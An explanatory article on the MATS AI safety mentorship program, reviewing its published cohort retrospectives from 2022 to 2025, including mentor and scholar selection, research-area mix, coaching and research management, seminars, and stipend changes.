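# The MATS cohort retrospectives, 2022–2025

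## What are the MATS retrospectives, and which cohorts do they cover?

MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced researchers who supervise them for a few months. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, and alignment is the part of it that deals with getting such systems to pursue the goals people want. MATS provides housing, offices and staff support. The participants, called scholars, spend their time on a research project, and most of them work in Berkeley, California. The program's front page in September 2026, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, gives the number of participants since late 2021 as 631.

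Starting in December 2023, MATS staff published four reports on how the program had gone, mostly on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field posts its work. Two are full retrospectives of single cohorts, Summer 2023 and Winter 2023-24. The other two are a survey of alumni from the first four programs and a report on the scholars who stayed on for about four more months in spring 2024.

Few comparable programs publish as much as MATS. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an outside review of several such programs, criticizes BlueDot Impact for reporting that a quarter of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months without giving a definition, denominator or method. LASR Labs's figure of 90% of alumni working in AI safety or security appears only in recruitment posts. The review lists MATS among the programs that publish reports, and finds that these programs give more modest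 numbers. But every MATS report is a self-assessment by MATS staff. Of the programs in the review, only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full.

### The theory of change

A theory of change is an account of how a program's activities lead to its intended result. The MATS theory of change starts from the premise that experienced safety researchers could train newcomers but have little time to spare. Rocket, Gil and colleagues note in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* that a mentor often has only an hour or two a week to talk with scholars about the technical side of their research. MATS therefore provides everything else a mentee needs, from housing and office space to logistics and coaching, so that taking on a mentee requires less of the mentor's time. Scholars learn research by doing it under supervision. Afterwards they join safety organizations,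 found new ones or work independently. Mentors get research assistance and practice at supervising.

The shortage also explains why MATS selects so strictly. In *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, the announcement of the second program, the organizers called mentor time their "limiting constraint" and wrote that they would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant". Mentors set their own questions for applicants and could leave the program at any time. The organizers also thought that many potential researchers were held back more by a lack of contacts, peers or money, which a program can supply, than by a lack of talent.

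In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues gave a further reason for strictness, which also appears in the summer report. They expect impact to be long-tailed, with a few scholars accounting for most of the good the program does. Neither retrospective tests this assumption. When a reader of the summer report guessed that the top one to five scholars might be responsible for most of the impact, the MATS team found this plausible and said they wanted to look into it.

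Money, more than mentor time, seems to have limited the number of places in these two programs. In both, MATS could not fund all the scholars its mentors were willing to take, and staff rationed places among mentors. In November 2023 Ryan Kidd, who managed and edited the summer report, wrote that MATS could support another 10 to 15 scholars, with seven more mentors, at $21,000 a scholar. Mentor time was also scarce. MATS had turned away only about two of the people who offered to mentor in Summer 2023, and 95% of the winter mentors said that time spent on one more scholar would have come out of their own projects.

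What MATS wants scholars to gain comes under three headings, which return throughout the surveys:

- **Depth** is a thorough understanding of one specialist area, with enough technical skill to do new research in it.
- **Breadth** is familiarity with the field's organizations and research agendas, a stock of useful results from neighbouring subjects, and the ability to review a literature.
- **Taste** is judgment about direction: which questions to take on, which assumptions to test, when to drop a line of work.

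*How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* gives an earlier version, which uses "epistemology" where the retrospectives use "taste". By the winter report, the definition of taste also included weighing the risk that safety research speeds up AI capabilities.

The program has three phases. In Summer 2023, the Training Phase ran remotely for most of June and consisted of a reading course and any other work mentors assigned. In the Research Phase, scholars spent eight weeks in Berkeley, from July to September, working on projects under their mentors, and presented their results at a closing symposium. Those accepted into the Extension Phase then worked more independently for about four months in London, in Berkeley or at home. Of the 69 people who began the training, 60 did the research and 25 went on to the extension.

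### From a six-week trial to an independent program

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) began the program as a trial in the autumn of 2021, with Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, as the only mentor. The organizers asked discussion leaders on an introductory AI safety course at Cambridge to suggest promising participants, then interviewed the people suggested. Those they chose were paid to spend ten hours a week for six weeks, mostly reading.

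The trial ended with a writing task in which each participant distilled an existing piece of research, usually an Alignment Forum post, from a selection Hubinger had made. A distillation is a clearer, expanded account of somebody else's idea. *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* says the organizers planned to publish 10 to 15 of these between 7 and 17 December 2021. Hubinger would judge each one to decide who went on to do original research with a mentor, and the organizers also invited readers to vote and comment. They promised a closing post with their takeaways, which would have been the program's first retrospective, but it is unclear whether it ever appeared.

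Two rounds of open applications followed in 2022. For the summer program, SERI listed six mentors, including Hubinger, John Wentworth and Beth Barnes. The schedule was four weeks of part-time reading, a two-week "research sprint" for scholars and mentors to try each other out, and eight weeks in Berkeley. Scholars would get $6,000 for the training and sprint and $16,000 at the end. In October, *SERI MATS Program* (Kidd, Warlop and Smith, 2022) announced the third program and listed 17 mentors. This program already had the three-phase structure that the retrospectives describe, with six weeks of online training, two months in Berkeley at the start of 2023, and possible two-month extensions in Berkeley or London.

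The grants grew at a similar rate. In November 2021, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, gave $195,000 for the first program to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that collaborated with SERI on the program. Its grants for the second cohort came to $1,008,127, about five times as much. Its grants for the third came to $1,538,000 and went to another organization, AI Safety Support. Open Philanthropy also gave Conjecture, an AI company, $457,380 for office space and operations in London so that one cohort could continue there. These grants total about $3.2 million, which understates what the early programs cost, since the Long-Term Future Fund, another grantmaker, had offered to pay the scholars' stipends for the third.

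MATS dropped "SERI" from its name during 2023. Job advertisements of 26 May and 6 June that year still used "SERI MATS", but by December the staff were writing "formerly SERI MATS". The original "ML Alignment Theory Scholars" also gained an ampersand, becoming "Alignment & Theory". The later name suits the program, which had moved a long way from its stated 2021 aim of getting more people working on alignment theory. Replying to a comment on the summer report, the MATS team described it as principally a program for "prosaic" alignment, which means work on systems built much like today's. In spring 2024 MATS still described itself as an initiative supported by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, but it is now an independent charity.

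### The four reports

MATS originally called the summer report a "postmortem" in its title. Commenters asked why, since the program seemed to have gone well. Someone replied that people now often use the word for any look back, but others still preferred "retrospective", apparently including Hubinger, whose forum name one of them cites. The team had no strong view and changed the title. The winter report followed in May 2024. In September, utilistrutil, Gil and colleagues (2024) published the alumni survey as *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (the lead author goes by a forum username). Henning Bartsch of MATS was the main author of the Spring 2024 extension report, which uses data up to early December 2024.

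| Report | Published | Authors | Program covered | Data sources | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 retrospective | December 2023 | Rocket and colleagues | MATS 4.0 (60 scholars) | Scholar surveys at the start and end of the Research Phase; mentor ratings; graded plans and talks | No overall count given |
| Winter 2023-24 retrospective | 11 May 2024 | Rocket and colleagues | MATS 5.0 (63 scholars) | The same, with more questions to mentors about what they gained | 56 scholars in the final survey; mentors rated 56 scholars |
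| Alumni analysis | 30 September 2024 | utilistrutil and colleagues | MATS 1.0 to 4.0 | One survey in early to mid 2024 | 72 alumni (46%) |
| Spring 2024 extension report | After early December 2024 | Henning Bartsch, with MATS staff | MATS 5.1 (36 scholars) | Survey at the end; survey and interviews about five months later; discussions with staff | 16 at the end; 18 at follow-up |

MATS reports career outcomes in a separate alumni analysis because they take time to appear. The winter retrospective came out eight weeks after its Research Phase ended, which was far too early to know what scholars would go on to do. One reader of the summer report said that a donor would mainly want to know whether the research was good and whether the scholars went on to do important work, and that average survey scores measure neither. The MATS team replied that they expected most of the program's effect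 to come through scholars' later careers, and that this takes about 3 to 12 months to show.

The two full retrospectives cover 123 of the 631 scholars, about a fifth, and the earliest that can be found is for the fourth program, Summer 2023. The main evidence for the 2022 cohorts is the announcements, the grant pages and the alumni survey. If the survey's 72 replies came from 46% of alumni, there were about 157 alumni. About 60 of them were from Summer 2023, so well over half of the people MATS surveyed came from the three earlier programs, which have no retrospective. But the survey analysis gives percentages only for all four programs together, so readers can't separate the results for the 2022 scholars.

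The record is also thinner for later cohorts. There is no known full retrospective of Summer 2024. MATS's *Summer 2025*, a short summary on the program's site, gives headcounts (98 scholars, 57 mentors), dates and a few lines on the closing symposium. Such summaries can leave out a lot. MATS's similar page for Summer 2023 gives the phases and research areas but none of the ratings in that cohort's full report. MATS did keep collecting data. An unsigned analysis of the program's selection process draws on an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, which had 123 respondents from programs 1.0 to 8.1, with the caveat that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to answer.

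### How the reports gather and score their data

Most of the numbers are self-reported. MATS asked scholars some of the same questions at the start and end of the Research Phase, such as how well they understood the agendas of the major alignment organizations or how many professionals they would feel comfortable asking for advice, and measured change by subtracting the first answer from the second. Scholars could not look up their first answers, which kept them from simply adding a point or two but also made the differences noisy. One summer scholar reported 30 professional contacts at the start and 20 at the end, which staff attributed to a change in how the scholar was judging. Two others rated their understanding of the field one point lower at the end. A commenter who had been through MATS thought the two scholars' understanding might really have got worse, because months on one narrow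 project leave less time for reading widely.

MATS relied on a single question at the end where it had asked nothing at the start. Summer scholars rated how much their technical skills had improved compared with the summer they would otherwise have had. This is harder to answer than a before-and-after question because scholars have to imagine that other summer.

Mentors rated scholars on depth, breadth and taste, and on how strongly they supported each scholar's research continuing. On the summer scales, a 5 for technical skill meant average for a researcher in that area and a 10 meant world class, while a 10 for taste meant the scholar "could be a research team lead". These ratings at least come from someone other than the scholar, but mentors have their own standards, as the summer report acknowledges, and not all of them filled in the survey.

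Scholars also had two graded assignments. The first was a research plan, due halfway through the Research Phase, which had to name a way AI could cause harm, explain how the research would help, and lay out a project. In Summer 2023, one staff member and seven alumni marked the plans against a rubric. The second was a symposium talk at the end, which peers scored out of 50 for content, 30 for motivation and 20 for style. The plan's grade counted towards admission to the Extension Phase, which makes it a less reliable measure of ability. Some scholars neglected the plan because they weren't applying for the extension or already had funding, and some mentors told their scholars to work on their research instead.

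For many ratings, the retrospectives give both the average and a Net Promoter Score (NPS), which companies use to measure customer satisfaction. People answer "how likely are you to recommend this to a friend or colleague?" on a scale from 1 to 10, and the score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below. Answers of 7 and 8 count only toward the total. The score ranges from −100 to +100.

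Suppose ten scholars answer 10, 10, 9, 9, 9, 8, 8, 7, 6 and 4. Five of them (50%) are at 9 or above and two (20%) are at 6 or below, so the NPS is +30. The average is 8.0. If all ten had answered 8, the average would be the same but the NPS would be zero, because the NPS depends heavily on how many people are enthusiastic.

MATS also applies the NPS formula to questions that aren't about recommending, such as how strongly a mentor supports a scholar's research continuing. On that question, 5 meant "on the fence", so a 6 was slightly favourable, but the formula counts it as negative.

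## Who was admitted, and what did they work on?

MATS chose its mentors first, and the mentors then chose the scholars. Staff thought mentors were the best judges of who could contribute to their own projects. The amount MATS could raise for a program also depended partly on how much funders liked the mentors. So the choice of mentors largely determined what a cohort would work on.

### Choosing mentors and dividing up the places

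Researchers who wanted to mentor sent an expression of interest, which MATS's executive team reviewed. For Summer 2023, the team considered how much the research might reduce catastrophic risk from AI, whether it had "exploration value" (a chance of opening up a new approach), how experienced the researcher was, and what they would do without MATS. The team also considered the effect on the field. In the winter report, Rocket and colleagues point out that a program of about 60 scholars, in a field of about 500 technical researchers, could unintentionally tilt the field towards one style of research. By then the team was also weighing the opinions of trusted experts.

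The team then divided the places by estimating what one more scholar would add in each stream, up to the maximum each mentor had asked for. An experienced mentor might get four scholars before a newer one got any, but a new mentor's first scholar could add more than an experienced mentor's eighth. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who works on mechanistic interpretability (explaining a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings), had ten of the winter cohort's scholars, about one in six.

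Summer 2023 had 15 mentors, 10 of whom were returning from the previous program. For winter 2023-24, the report gives 20 mentors in its opening but later names 23, of whom 7 were returning and 16 were new. The difference is probably because four of the 23 came from New York University's Alignment Research Group, which *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24* lists as a group. Counting that group as one mentor gives 20. MATS's page on the cohort gives 20 mentors "including 16 new", which seems to mix the two counts.

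By Winter 2024-25, far more people wanted to mentor than MATS could support. That round's 87 applicants asked for a total of 223 scholars, and MATS planned to take about 80. Filan and Kidd's *MATS mentor selection* describes how staff relied on advisors for much of the judging. Staff invited about 30 advisors and got 12, from AI companies' safety teams, nonprofits, policy think tanks and grantmakers. The advisors scored candidates from 1 to 10, and the median candidate had four reviews. MATS generally accepted people who averaged 7 or more and chose some between 5 and 7 to broaden the research mix. It also accepted one late applicant who was very prominent in the field. The round ended up with 38 mentors and 77 scholars.

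MATS at first kept the advisors anonymous so that they would rate candidates frankly. A commenter objected that outsiders could check almost nothing from totals, such as how many advisors worked on a given topic. MATS later published 10 of the 12 names. At least three of them (Nanda, Ethan Perez and Lee Sharkey) had been MATS mentors. Advisors had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored any ratings they gave themselves.

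### How mentors screened applicants

Each mentor set questions or tasks for their own stream and picked from its applicants. Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability and show him their progress. David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", asked his applicants for their favourite formalization of a stochastic hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines smooth change, sudden jumps and chance.

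| | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 461 | 429 |
| Accepted into the Training Phase | 69 | 30 (Nanda's stream only) |
| Scholars in the Research Phase | 60 | 63 |
| Research Phase scholars as a share of applicants | 13% | 15% |
| Range of acceptance rates between mentors | 0% to 31% | 2.6% to 33% |
| Applied for the extension | 33 | 50 |
| Accepted for the extension | 25 (76%) | 36 (72%) |

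Both reports give an overall acceptance rate of 15%, but the summer figure is for entry to the Training Phase and the winter figure is for entry to the Research Phase. The summer rate for entry to the Research Phase was 13%. The winter rate looks higher when measured at first acceptance, because Nanda took 30 people into his training and kept ten. Counting all 30, about 83 people, or 19% of applicants, were initially accepted.

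The summer range starts at 0% because one mentor found no application good enough and accepted nobody. Most of the nine summer trainees who did not continue past the training were in two streams, whose mentors had told them their chances beforehand. Those mentors chose who would continue based mainly on a research sprint at the end of the training.

### The case for hard screening, and its cost

MATS argues for difficult applications partly because it believes a few scholars will account for most of the program's good. If so, the most important task in selection is to distinguish excellent applicants from merely good ones, which easy questions can't do. Staff also justified the high bar by noting that, for 74% of the winter mentors who answered, mentoring took time from the projects they pursued outside MATS.

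Rocket and colleagues acknowledge in the summer report that hard applications put off some promising people, but neither retrospective estimates how many. The winter report adds, based on conversations with past applicants and scholars, that applicants often find the tasks fun and useful. Those conversations are unlikely to have included people who saw a ten-hour task and gave up.

After Summer 2023, staff wanted to screen applicants more rigorously. They thought some scholars in the Research Phase were unlikely to do research good enough to justify mentoring them, and that a better application could have identified these people. There were also too few places. The winter report describes the applicants who narrowly missed out as "generally quite talented", which suggests that more funding would have let MATS admit more good scholars without lowering its standards much.

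The main change for the winter was a programming test. MATS paid CodeSignal, a testing company, to test applicants to streams that run experiments on machine learning models. The budget covered only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors still had to read every application to decide who should take the test. Among accepted scholars, 40% scored a perfect 600, compared with 15% of applicants.

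The gap in scores between accepted scholars and applicants is weak evidence that the test finds better researchers. Mentors could take the scores into account when choosing, so we would expect a gap whether or not good programmers go on to do better safety research. Mentors also turned down some people with perfect scores. One mentor rejected an applicant with a perfect score and another with a near-perfect one, then said in a later survey that they wished their applicants had more programming experience. The real test of the screening would be to compare scores at application with how scholars did afterwards, and neither retrospective does this.

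### Scholars' backgrounds and the extension

MATS told winter applicants that its ideal candidate had done technical research at postgraduate level, wanted a career reducing risks from AI, and knew the field about as well as someone who had finished an introductory alignment course. For some mentors, engineering experience could replace research experience. Staff also encouraged people who didn't fit the description to apply.

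The cohorts were well educated but fairly early in their careers. In Summer 2023, 13% of scholars had a PhD and another 10% were working on one. In the winter cohort, 10% had a PhD, about 18% were working on one, and 3% had no college education. Students made up 30% of the summer cohort and 48% of the winter cohort. Each cohort had about 60 people, so one scholar accounts for more than 1.5 percentage points. The small drop in PhD holders therefore means little, but the rise in students is large enough to notice. Both reports say MATS still wanted to reach more experienced researchers and engineers.

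After the winter program, 36 scholars went on to the extension, compared with 25 after the summer program. The number rose because a larger share of scholars applied, 79% in the winter compared with 55% in the summer. The acceptance rate fell slightly, with two winter applications still pending.

Staff decided whom to admit to the extension based on mentors' endorsements, research plan grades, and whether a scholar had outside funding. They treated that funding as an independent judgment of the research. In the winter, funders may have decided most cases. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for 30 of the 42 scholars who applied to it for the extension, and five others already had grants they could use. The total of 35 is close to the number MATS admitted. By Summer 2025, according to *Apply to MATS 8.0*, decisions were based largely on mentors' endorsements and a double-blind review of research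 plans. MATS puts the acceptance rate in recent cohorts at roughly 80%.

### The research mix

About a third of the final projects in Summer 2023 tested or demonstrated what AI models can do or tend to do ("evals and demos"), and about a fifth were on mechanistic interpretability. Some projects fell into more than one category, and not every scholar's work appeared at the symposium.

Interpretability took up more of the winter program, but there are three figures for how much, and they measure different things:

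- 52% of symposium presentations involved interpretability of any kind, which filled the whole first day.
- 37% of talks involved mechanistic interpretability in particular.
- 44% of scholars' research was on interpretability, by a count that Ryan Kidd gave in the comments.

Only the 37% figure is close to comparable with the summer cohort's one-fifth, and by that measure mechanistic interpretability nearly doubled its share from one cohort to the next. In Kidd's count, evals and demos made up another 18%, oversight and control (supervising AI systems and limiting the damage they could do) 17%, agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems) 8%, and formal verification (using mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification) 3%.

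MATS thought the winter program had too much mechanistic interpretability and said it would cut back. A commenter asked whether it had, since the Summer 2024 list still included many interpretability mentors. Kidd replied that the targets were 35% of scholar research on interpretability, 27% on oversight and control, and 17% on evals and demos. One mentor had counted 11 interpretability mentors out of 39 for the coming summer, compared with about 8 out of 23 in the winter. Nanda objected that the number of scholars matters much more than the number of mentors, and gave his own ten scholars as an example.

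There is no published breakdown of scholars for Summer 2024, so it is unknown whether MATS met the 35% target. The nearest evidence is from the following program, Winter 2024-25, in which 23% of scholars had a mentor in interpretability, 31% in oversight and control, and 22% in evaluations. These figures classify scholars by their mentor's field, so they aren't strictly comparable with Kidd's. But the cut to interpretability is large, and MATS made it mostly by turning mentors away. It accepted 7 of the 24 interpretability researchers who applied to mentor, compared with 11 of the 18 in oversight and control.

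### Did MATS favour research with quick, legible results?

Commenters on both retrospectives argued about whether this was the right mix. One reader of the summer report thought the amount of work on evals and mechanistic interpretability showed a preference for projects with clear feedback and easily judged results over speculative and neglected agendas. The reader called this "Goodhart-ing", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target.

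Kidd disagreed. He said projects that often "touch reality" tend to have the highest expected value, and that MATS backs speculative work mainly for its exploration value and as a hedge. He also listed less established work from the same cohort, including agent foundations, cooperation between AI systems, and activation engineering. MATS scholars had helped to pioneer activation engineering, which steers a model by altering its internal activity.

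Someone then asked the reader what shares would have looked right. The reader suggested maybe half the actual ones or even less, especially for evals and demos, but warned that it was hard to be confident. Nobody in the exchange could show what the ideal mix would be.

Kidd conceded that the choice of mentors depended partly on funders' preferences, although he said MATS largely agreed with them, and he asked for introductions to large funders who would support more speculative work. The funders' influence seems to be the strongest point in the critic's favor. MATS had turned away only about two would-be mentors that summer, so it couldn't have changed the mix much by choosing differently among those who offered. It would have had to recruit other mentors or divide the places differently, and funders would have had to agree to either.

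### AI companies and governance

A survey for the program's career fair started an argument in the comments on the winter report. The 23 scholars who responded were most interested in meeting Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Akash, a commenter who works in AI policy, doubted that these were the best places for most scholars. He suggested the British and American governments' AI safety institutes, METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or new organizations.

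Kidd attributed this to most scholars working in areas where AI companies have world-leading teams, and to new organizations struggling to find funding. He also warned against reading much into the survey, which asked whom to invite to a fair. Nanda, a DeepMind employee who called himself "obviously pretty biased", argued that alignment teams at these companies do good work and teach engineering well, and that some research needs direct access to the most advanced models. He was sceptical of inexperienced researchers founding organizations.

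Akash replied that MATS picks both the mentors and the scholars, so its choices partly determine their interests. He pointed to ERA, another fellowship, which was giving two thirds of its places to governance projects. He also thought AI companies could attract and pay for talent much more easily than governments. He accepted that sending people to the companies might do some good, but asked whether it was the best use of the program.

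They also disagreed about scholars' motives. Kidd noted that mentors had rated 85% of winter scholars at least 6 out of 10 for motivation to reduce AI risk. Another commenter answered that many of those mentors worked at AI companies. Kidd then reported that 63% of the scholars rated 5 or lower had a mentor at one of these companies, compared with 27% of those rated higher. He thought company mentors were stricter judges, or had more scholars who were weakly motivated, or probably both. The commenter found the second explanation much more likely, but the ratings can't distinguish between the two.

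In MATS's defence, Kidd said it had tried and failed to find governance mentors. Two governance researchers had joined in Winter 2022-23, but neither took scholars beyond the training. For Summer 2023, MATS approached seven people, and one was interested. For the two programs after Winter 2023-24, it approached 25 and heard from seven more who were interested. Kidd thought other fellowships were already using most of the available people, and that MATS's links to alignment and the Berkeley scene might deter some people. By then he had four governance mentors for Summer 2024, which pleased Akash.

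Later numbers only partly support the view that MATS simply lacked governance mentors. For Winter 2024-25, 15 people applied to mentor in governance and strategy, and MATS accepted six, about the same proportion as for all mentor applicants. But those six mentors had only eight scholars, while seven interpretability mentors had 18. Governance mentors may have asked for fewer scholars, and no published figures rule that out. Only 10% of that cohort worked in governance, compared with two thirds at ERA. By Summer 2026 the program had streams in policy and strategy, technical governance and compute governance, according to a copy of MATS's page kept by Longterm Wiki.

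### Growth since the retrospectives

The number of mentors has grown much faster than the number of scholars.

| Program | Scholars | Mentors | Scholars per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023-24 | 63 | 20 or 23 | 2.7 to 3.2 |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | about 2.3 |
| Winter 2024-25 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

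The Summer 2024 figures come from *Michael Pearce*, a MATS profile of a researcher that includes a summary of the cohort, and the Summer 2026 figures come from the copied page. Some mentors share scholars, so the last column understates how many people are in a typical stream. A shortage of willing mentors no longer looks like the main limit on the program's size, since 115 people applied to mentor for Summer 2025 and MATS took about half.

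Interest from prospective scholars also rose. In 2024 Kidd charted the research interests of 1,331 applicants to the Summer 2024 or Winter 2024-25 cohorts. According to the unsigned analysis of MATS's selection process, Summer 2026 had about 2,200 applicants and about 120 offers, which would be an acceptance rate of about 5%.

The application process has also become longer. Applicants now start with a general form and, depending on the stream, may then have to complete interviews, work tests, coding assessments or writing samples. According to the general guidance on its site, MATS may also contact applicants' references and may disqualify anyone who uses a language model to write an application, unless a particular form or test allows it.

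## How did the program change from one cohort to the next?

After Summer 2023, MATS changed much about the coaching, teaching and pay that accompany a scholar's work with a mentor, and about the months that follow it. Each report lists problems and planned changes, so readers can follow many of them into the next cohort. But staff didn't always check whether a change had solved the problem it was meant to address.

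### From confidential coaching to Research Management

In Winter 2022-23, MATS introduced Scholar Support, optional one-to-one coaching by its staff on things mentors had little time for, such as planning a project or overcoming procrastination. According to *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, one aim was to resolve problems that scholars would not take to their mentor.

The reasoning comes from a post Ryan Kidd wrote that December, *Air-gapping evaluation and support* (Kidd, 2022), which argued that evaluators and supporters need to be separate people. An evaluator, such as an employer, looks for flaws and wants all the relevant information. A supporter, such as a counsellor, also needs to hear unflattering things, but someone with a drug problem may not seek help if their employer could find out. An evaluator can promise not to hold such things against anyone, but it is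 hard to make that promise convincing. Kidd therefore wanted an "air gap", meaning that supporters would not tell evaluators what they heard unless somebody was at risk of harm. He gave the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism as an example of such a confidential service, but a commenter replied that this team was not air-gapped.

MATS mentors help decide who gets into the extension, and grantmakers may ask for their opinion of scholars. Scholar Support staff therefore kept their conversations with scholars confidential from mentors. A reader of the summer report found this confidentiality useful but thought mentors should at least get anonymized figures, such as how many scholars were depressed.

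In Summer 2023, five coaches held 197 meetings with 49 of the 60 scholars, and ten scholars accounted for half the hours. In written feedback, scholars most often mentioned help with career planning and setting priorities. Rocket and colleagues also asked how much of the coaching's value a mentor could have provided, given the time. Half of the scholars answered "some", 35% little or none, and 15% nearly all. Fifty-five percent thought their mentor probably or definitely wouldn't have given them more time if asked.

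By the end of the summer, staff thought strict confidentiality had too many drawbacks. Coaches did not usually meet mentors, so they could lose track of what a mentor wanted as the research changed direction. Mentors learned nothing from coaches about how their scholars were doing. Two scholars with the same mentor could also have different coaches, which made shared problems hard to spot.

During the autumn 2023 extension, a MATS coordinator in London tried holding a compulsory weekly check-in with each scholar working under one mentor, Ethan Perez. The check-ins covered the project's progress, obstacles, computing needs and any feedback for Perez, and the coordinator summarized the answers for him every week. Perez said the summaries gave him almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins, and he wished they had started sooner. MATS then made this service, called Research Management,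 its main form of support for the winter cohort.

The trade-off was that scholars now had to be careful about what they told the person supporting them, because that person also reported to their mentor. Staff had said in the summer report that they would pass information to mentors only with the scholar's consent, but a struggling scholar still had to decide what to disclose. One mentor in the winter cohort liked having a check on anything the scholar had not mentioned directly, which is the kind of information Kidd had wanted to protect.

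Staff reasonably countered in the winter report that when everybody gets a research manager by default, no one has to worry about how it looks to ask for help. This makes it easier to meet with a manager, though not necessarily to be candid. Some scholars clearly confided in their managers, and one described having someone they could "safely talk with". But MATS published no figures on whether scholars held anything back, so there is no way to tell how much the change reduced candour. Scholars could still take personal problems to a Community Manager, whose work MATS kept separate from evaluation where it thought this appropriate.

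### Did scholars prefer the new service?

Scholars' ratings of the two services were very similar.

| | Scholar Support, Summer 2023 | Research Management, Winter 2023-24 |
|---|---|---|
| How scholars came to use it | By booking a session | By default |
| Average likelihood of recommending it | 7.9/10 | 7.9/10 |
| Net Promoter Score | +28 | +23 |
| Equivalent grant, mean | $3,705 | $1,711 |
| Equivalent grant, median | $750 | $1,000 |
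| Extra productive hours, mean | 22 | 21 |
| Extra productive hours, median | 8 | 10 |

The "equivalent grant" is the amount of money a scholar would have been equally happy to receive instead of the meetings. Scholar Support looks more than twice as valuable by the mean, but that mean includes one answer of $40,000. Staff checked that this was not a typo, and the scholar cited help with project selection, career advice and support during difficulties.

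The number of people who answered the grant question is not public, but answers to the question on productive hours totaled 658 with a mean of 22, which implies about 30 respondents. If 30 people also answered the grant question, their answers totaled about $111,000. The 29 answers other than the $40,000 one would then average about $2,450, so that one answer raised the mean by about half.

The remaining gap still doesn't show that Scholar Support was better:

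- MATS put the summer question only to scholars who had attended at least one session. The winter answers add up to $95,810, which at a mean of $1,711 makes 56 people. That is everyone who filled in the final survey, apparently including the 8% who never met a research manager.
- The winter program was two weeks longer, and its scholars were different people with different managers.
- The medians favour Research Management.

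The five-point difference in Net Promoter Score is also too small to mean much. With about 30 summer respondents, one person answering 8 instead of 9 would lower the score by more than three points.

Scholars' ratings also leave out the views of mentors, who were half the reason for the change. The average mentor gave Research Management 7.7/10, with a score of +7, and the median mentor valued it at $3,000 and four extra productive hours. All but one respondent wanted to keep the same manager. But 40% suggested that their manager could have more research experience, and MATS made this a priority when hiring for the next program.

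The role has since taken on much of the old coaching. MATS's job advertisement *Research Manager* still describes managers talking to both scholars and mentors. In *What I like about MATS and research management*, a London staff member writes that mentors by default meet participants for 30 minutes a week and discuss only research. The manager helps with "literally everything else", including career plans, conflicts and sleep, and also helps MATS track how engaged participants are. Managers now also rate returning mentors, and *MATS mentor selection* explains that these ratings influence how many scholars each mentor gets.

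### The introductory course and the seminars

Summer scholars were supposed to begin by taking Alignment 201, an existing course on AI safety, through four remote discussion sessions. About a quarter attended none, and about 15% attended all four. Many mentors had set their own reading, and some told scholars to give the course a low priority. Scholars rated it 6.8/10 on average, with a Net Promoter Score of −18. Some wanted more advanced conversations, and others wanted a slower pace.

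Staff had also noticed that scholars' research plans described projects well but were much worse at explaining how they would reduce the risk from AI. *MATS AI Safety Strategy Curriculum* argues that researchers who can't explain this may choose unimportant problems or do work that mainly makes AI more capable. For the winter, MATS replaced the course with seven weekly discussions on questions that should affect what a researcher works on, such as how hard alignment is and what governance could achieve. In the fourth week, scholars looked at a diagram by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and discussed which parts of the problem their own project would help with.

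The discussions weren't very popular either. The median scholar attended four of the seven, and about 57% wanted fewer, including 6% who wanted many fewer. One scholar said that a session and its reading took about half a day, which became harder to spare as deadlines approached. Another found the content basic for anyone who already read LessWrong. Many wanted stronger facilitation.

Some evidence suggests that scholars got better at explaining the point of their research. In the summer, they tended to lose the most marks on the sections about how AI could cause harm and how their work would help. In the winter, the median mark for explaining how the work would help was 32 out of 40, the same as for the planned activities. The overall grade barely changed, from an average of 74 to a median of 76. The discussions may have helped, but any improvement can't be attributed to them alone, because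 the graders were different and MATS had also redesigned the assignment and held a workshop on it.

For Summer 2024, MATS cut the series to five weeks. *MATS AI Safety Strategy Curriculum v2* (Filan, 2024) explains that scholars had struggled to find time later in the program and that many couldn't finish the reading. Each week now had a short list of core texts, and facilitators got summaries of the readings for some weeks. MATS had also promised to make the discussions opt-in, but Filan doesn't say whether it did.

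There were also too many seminars. MATS hosted 23 in Summer 2023 and decided that the breadth wasn't worth the low attendance. Important announcements got lost among so many events, and at least once a sizable fraction of scholars didn't know about an imminent deadline. Staff planned 12 to 16 seminars for the winter and held 12.

Winter scholars gave these seminars an average of 6.8/10. A third of the ratings were for events that exceeded expectations, and 23% were for events that fell short. Without winter attendance figures, it's unclear whether the cut solved the original problem. Summer scholars rated in-person seminars 0.9 points higher than remote ones, which suggested that holding more in person might also help. Staff were cautious about this result because speakers' ability to come in person depended on whether they lived nearby.

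### The stipend cut

Summer 2023 scholars received $40 an hour. MATS then asked alumni for the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average was $2,160 a month, or $13.50 an hour for a 40-hour week, and 35% would have participated without a stipend. Among the rest, the average was $3,486 a month. For the winter cohort, MATS and AI Safety Support, which offered the stipends, settled on $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month, which would have been enough for 85% of the alumni. Because the Research Phase grew from eight weeks to ten, a scholar's total stipend for it fell only from $12,800 to $12,000.

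According to the winter report, paying scholars $30 an hour instead of $40 let MATS accept about 18 more of them. Counting only Research Phase stipends, the increase is about 16. Ten weeks at $30 an hour cost $12,000 for each scholar, or $756,000 for all 63. At $40 an hour, each scholar would have cost $16,000, so the same money would have paid for about 47.

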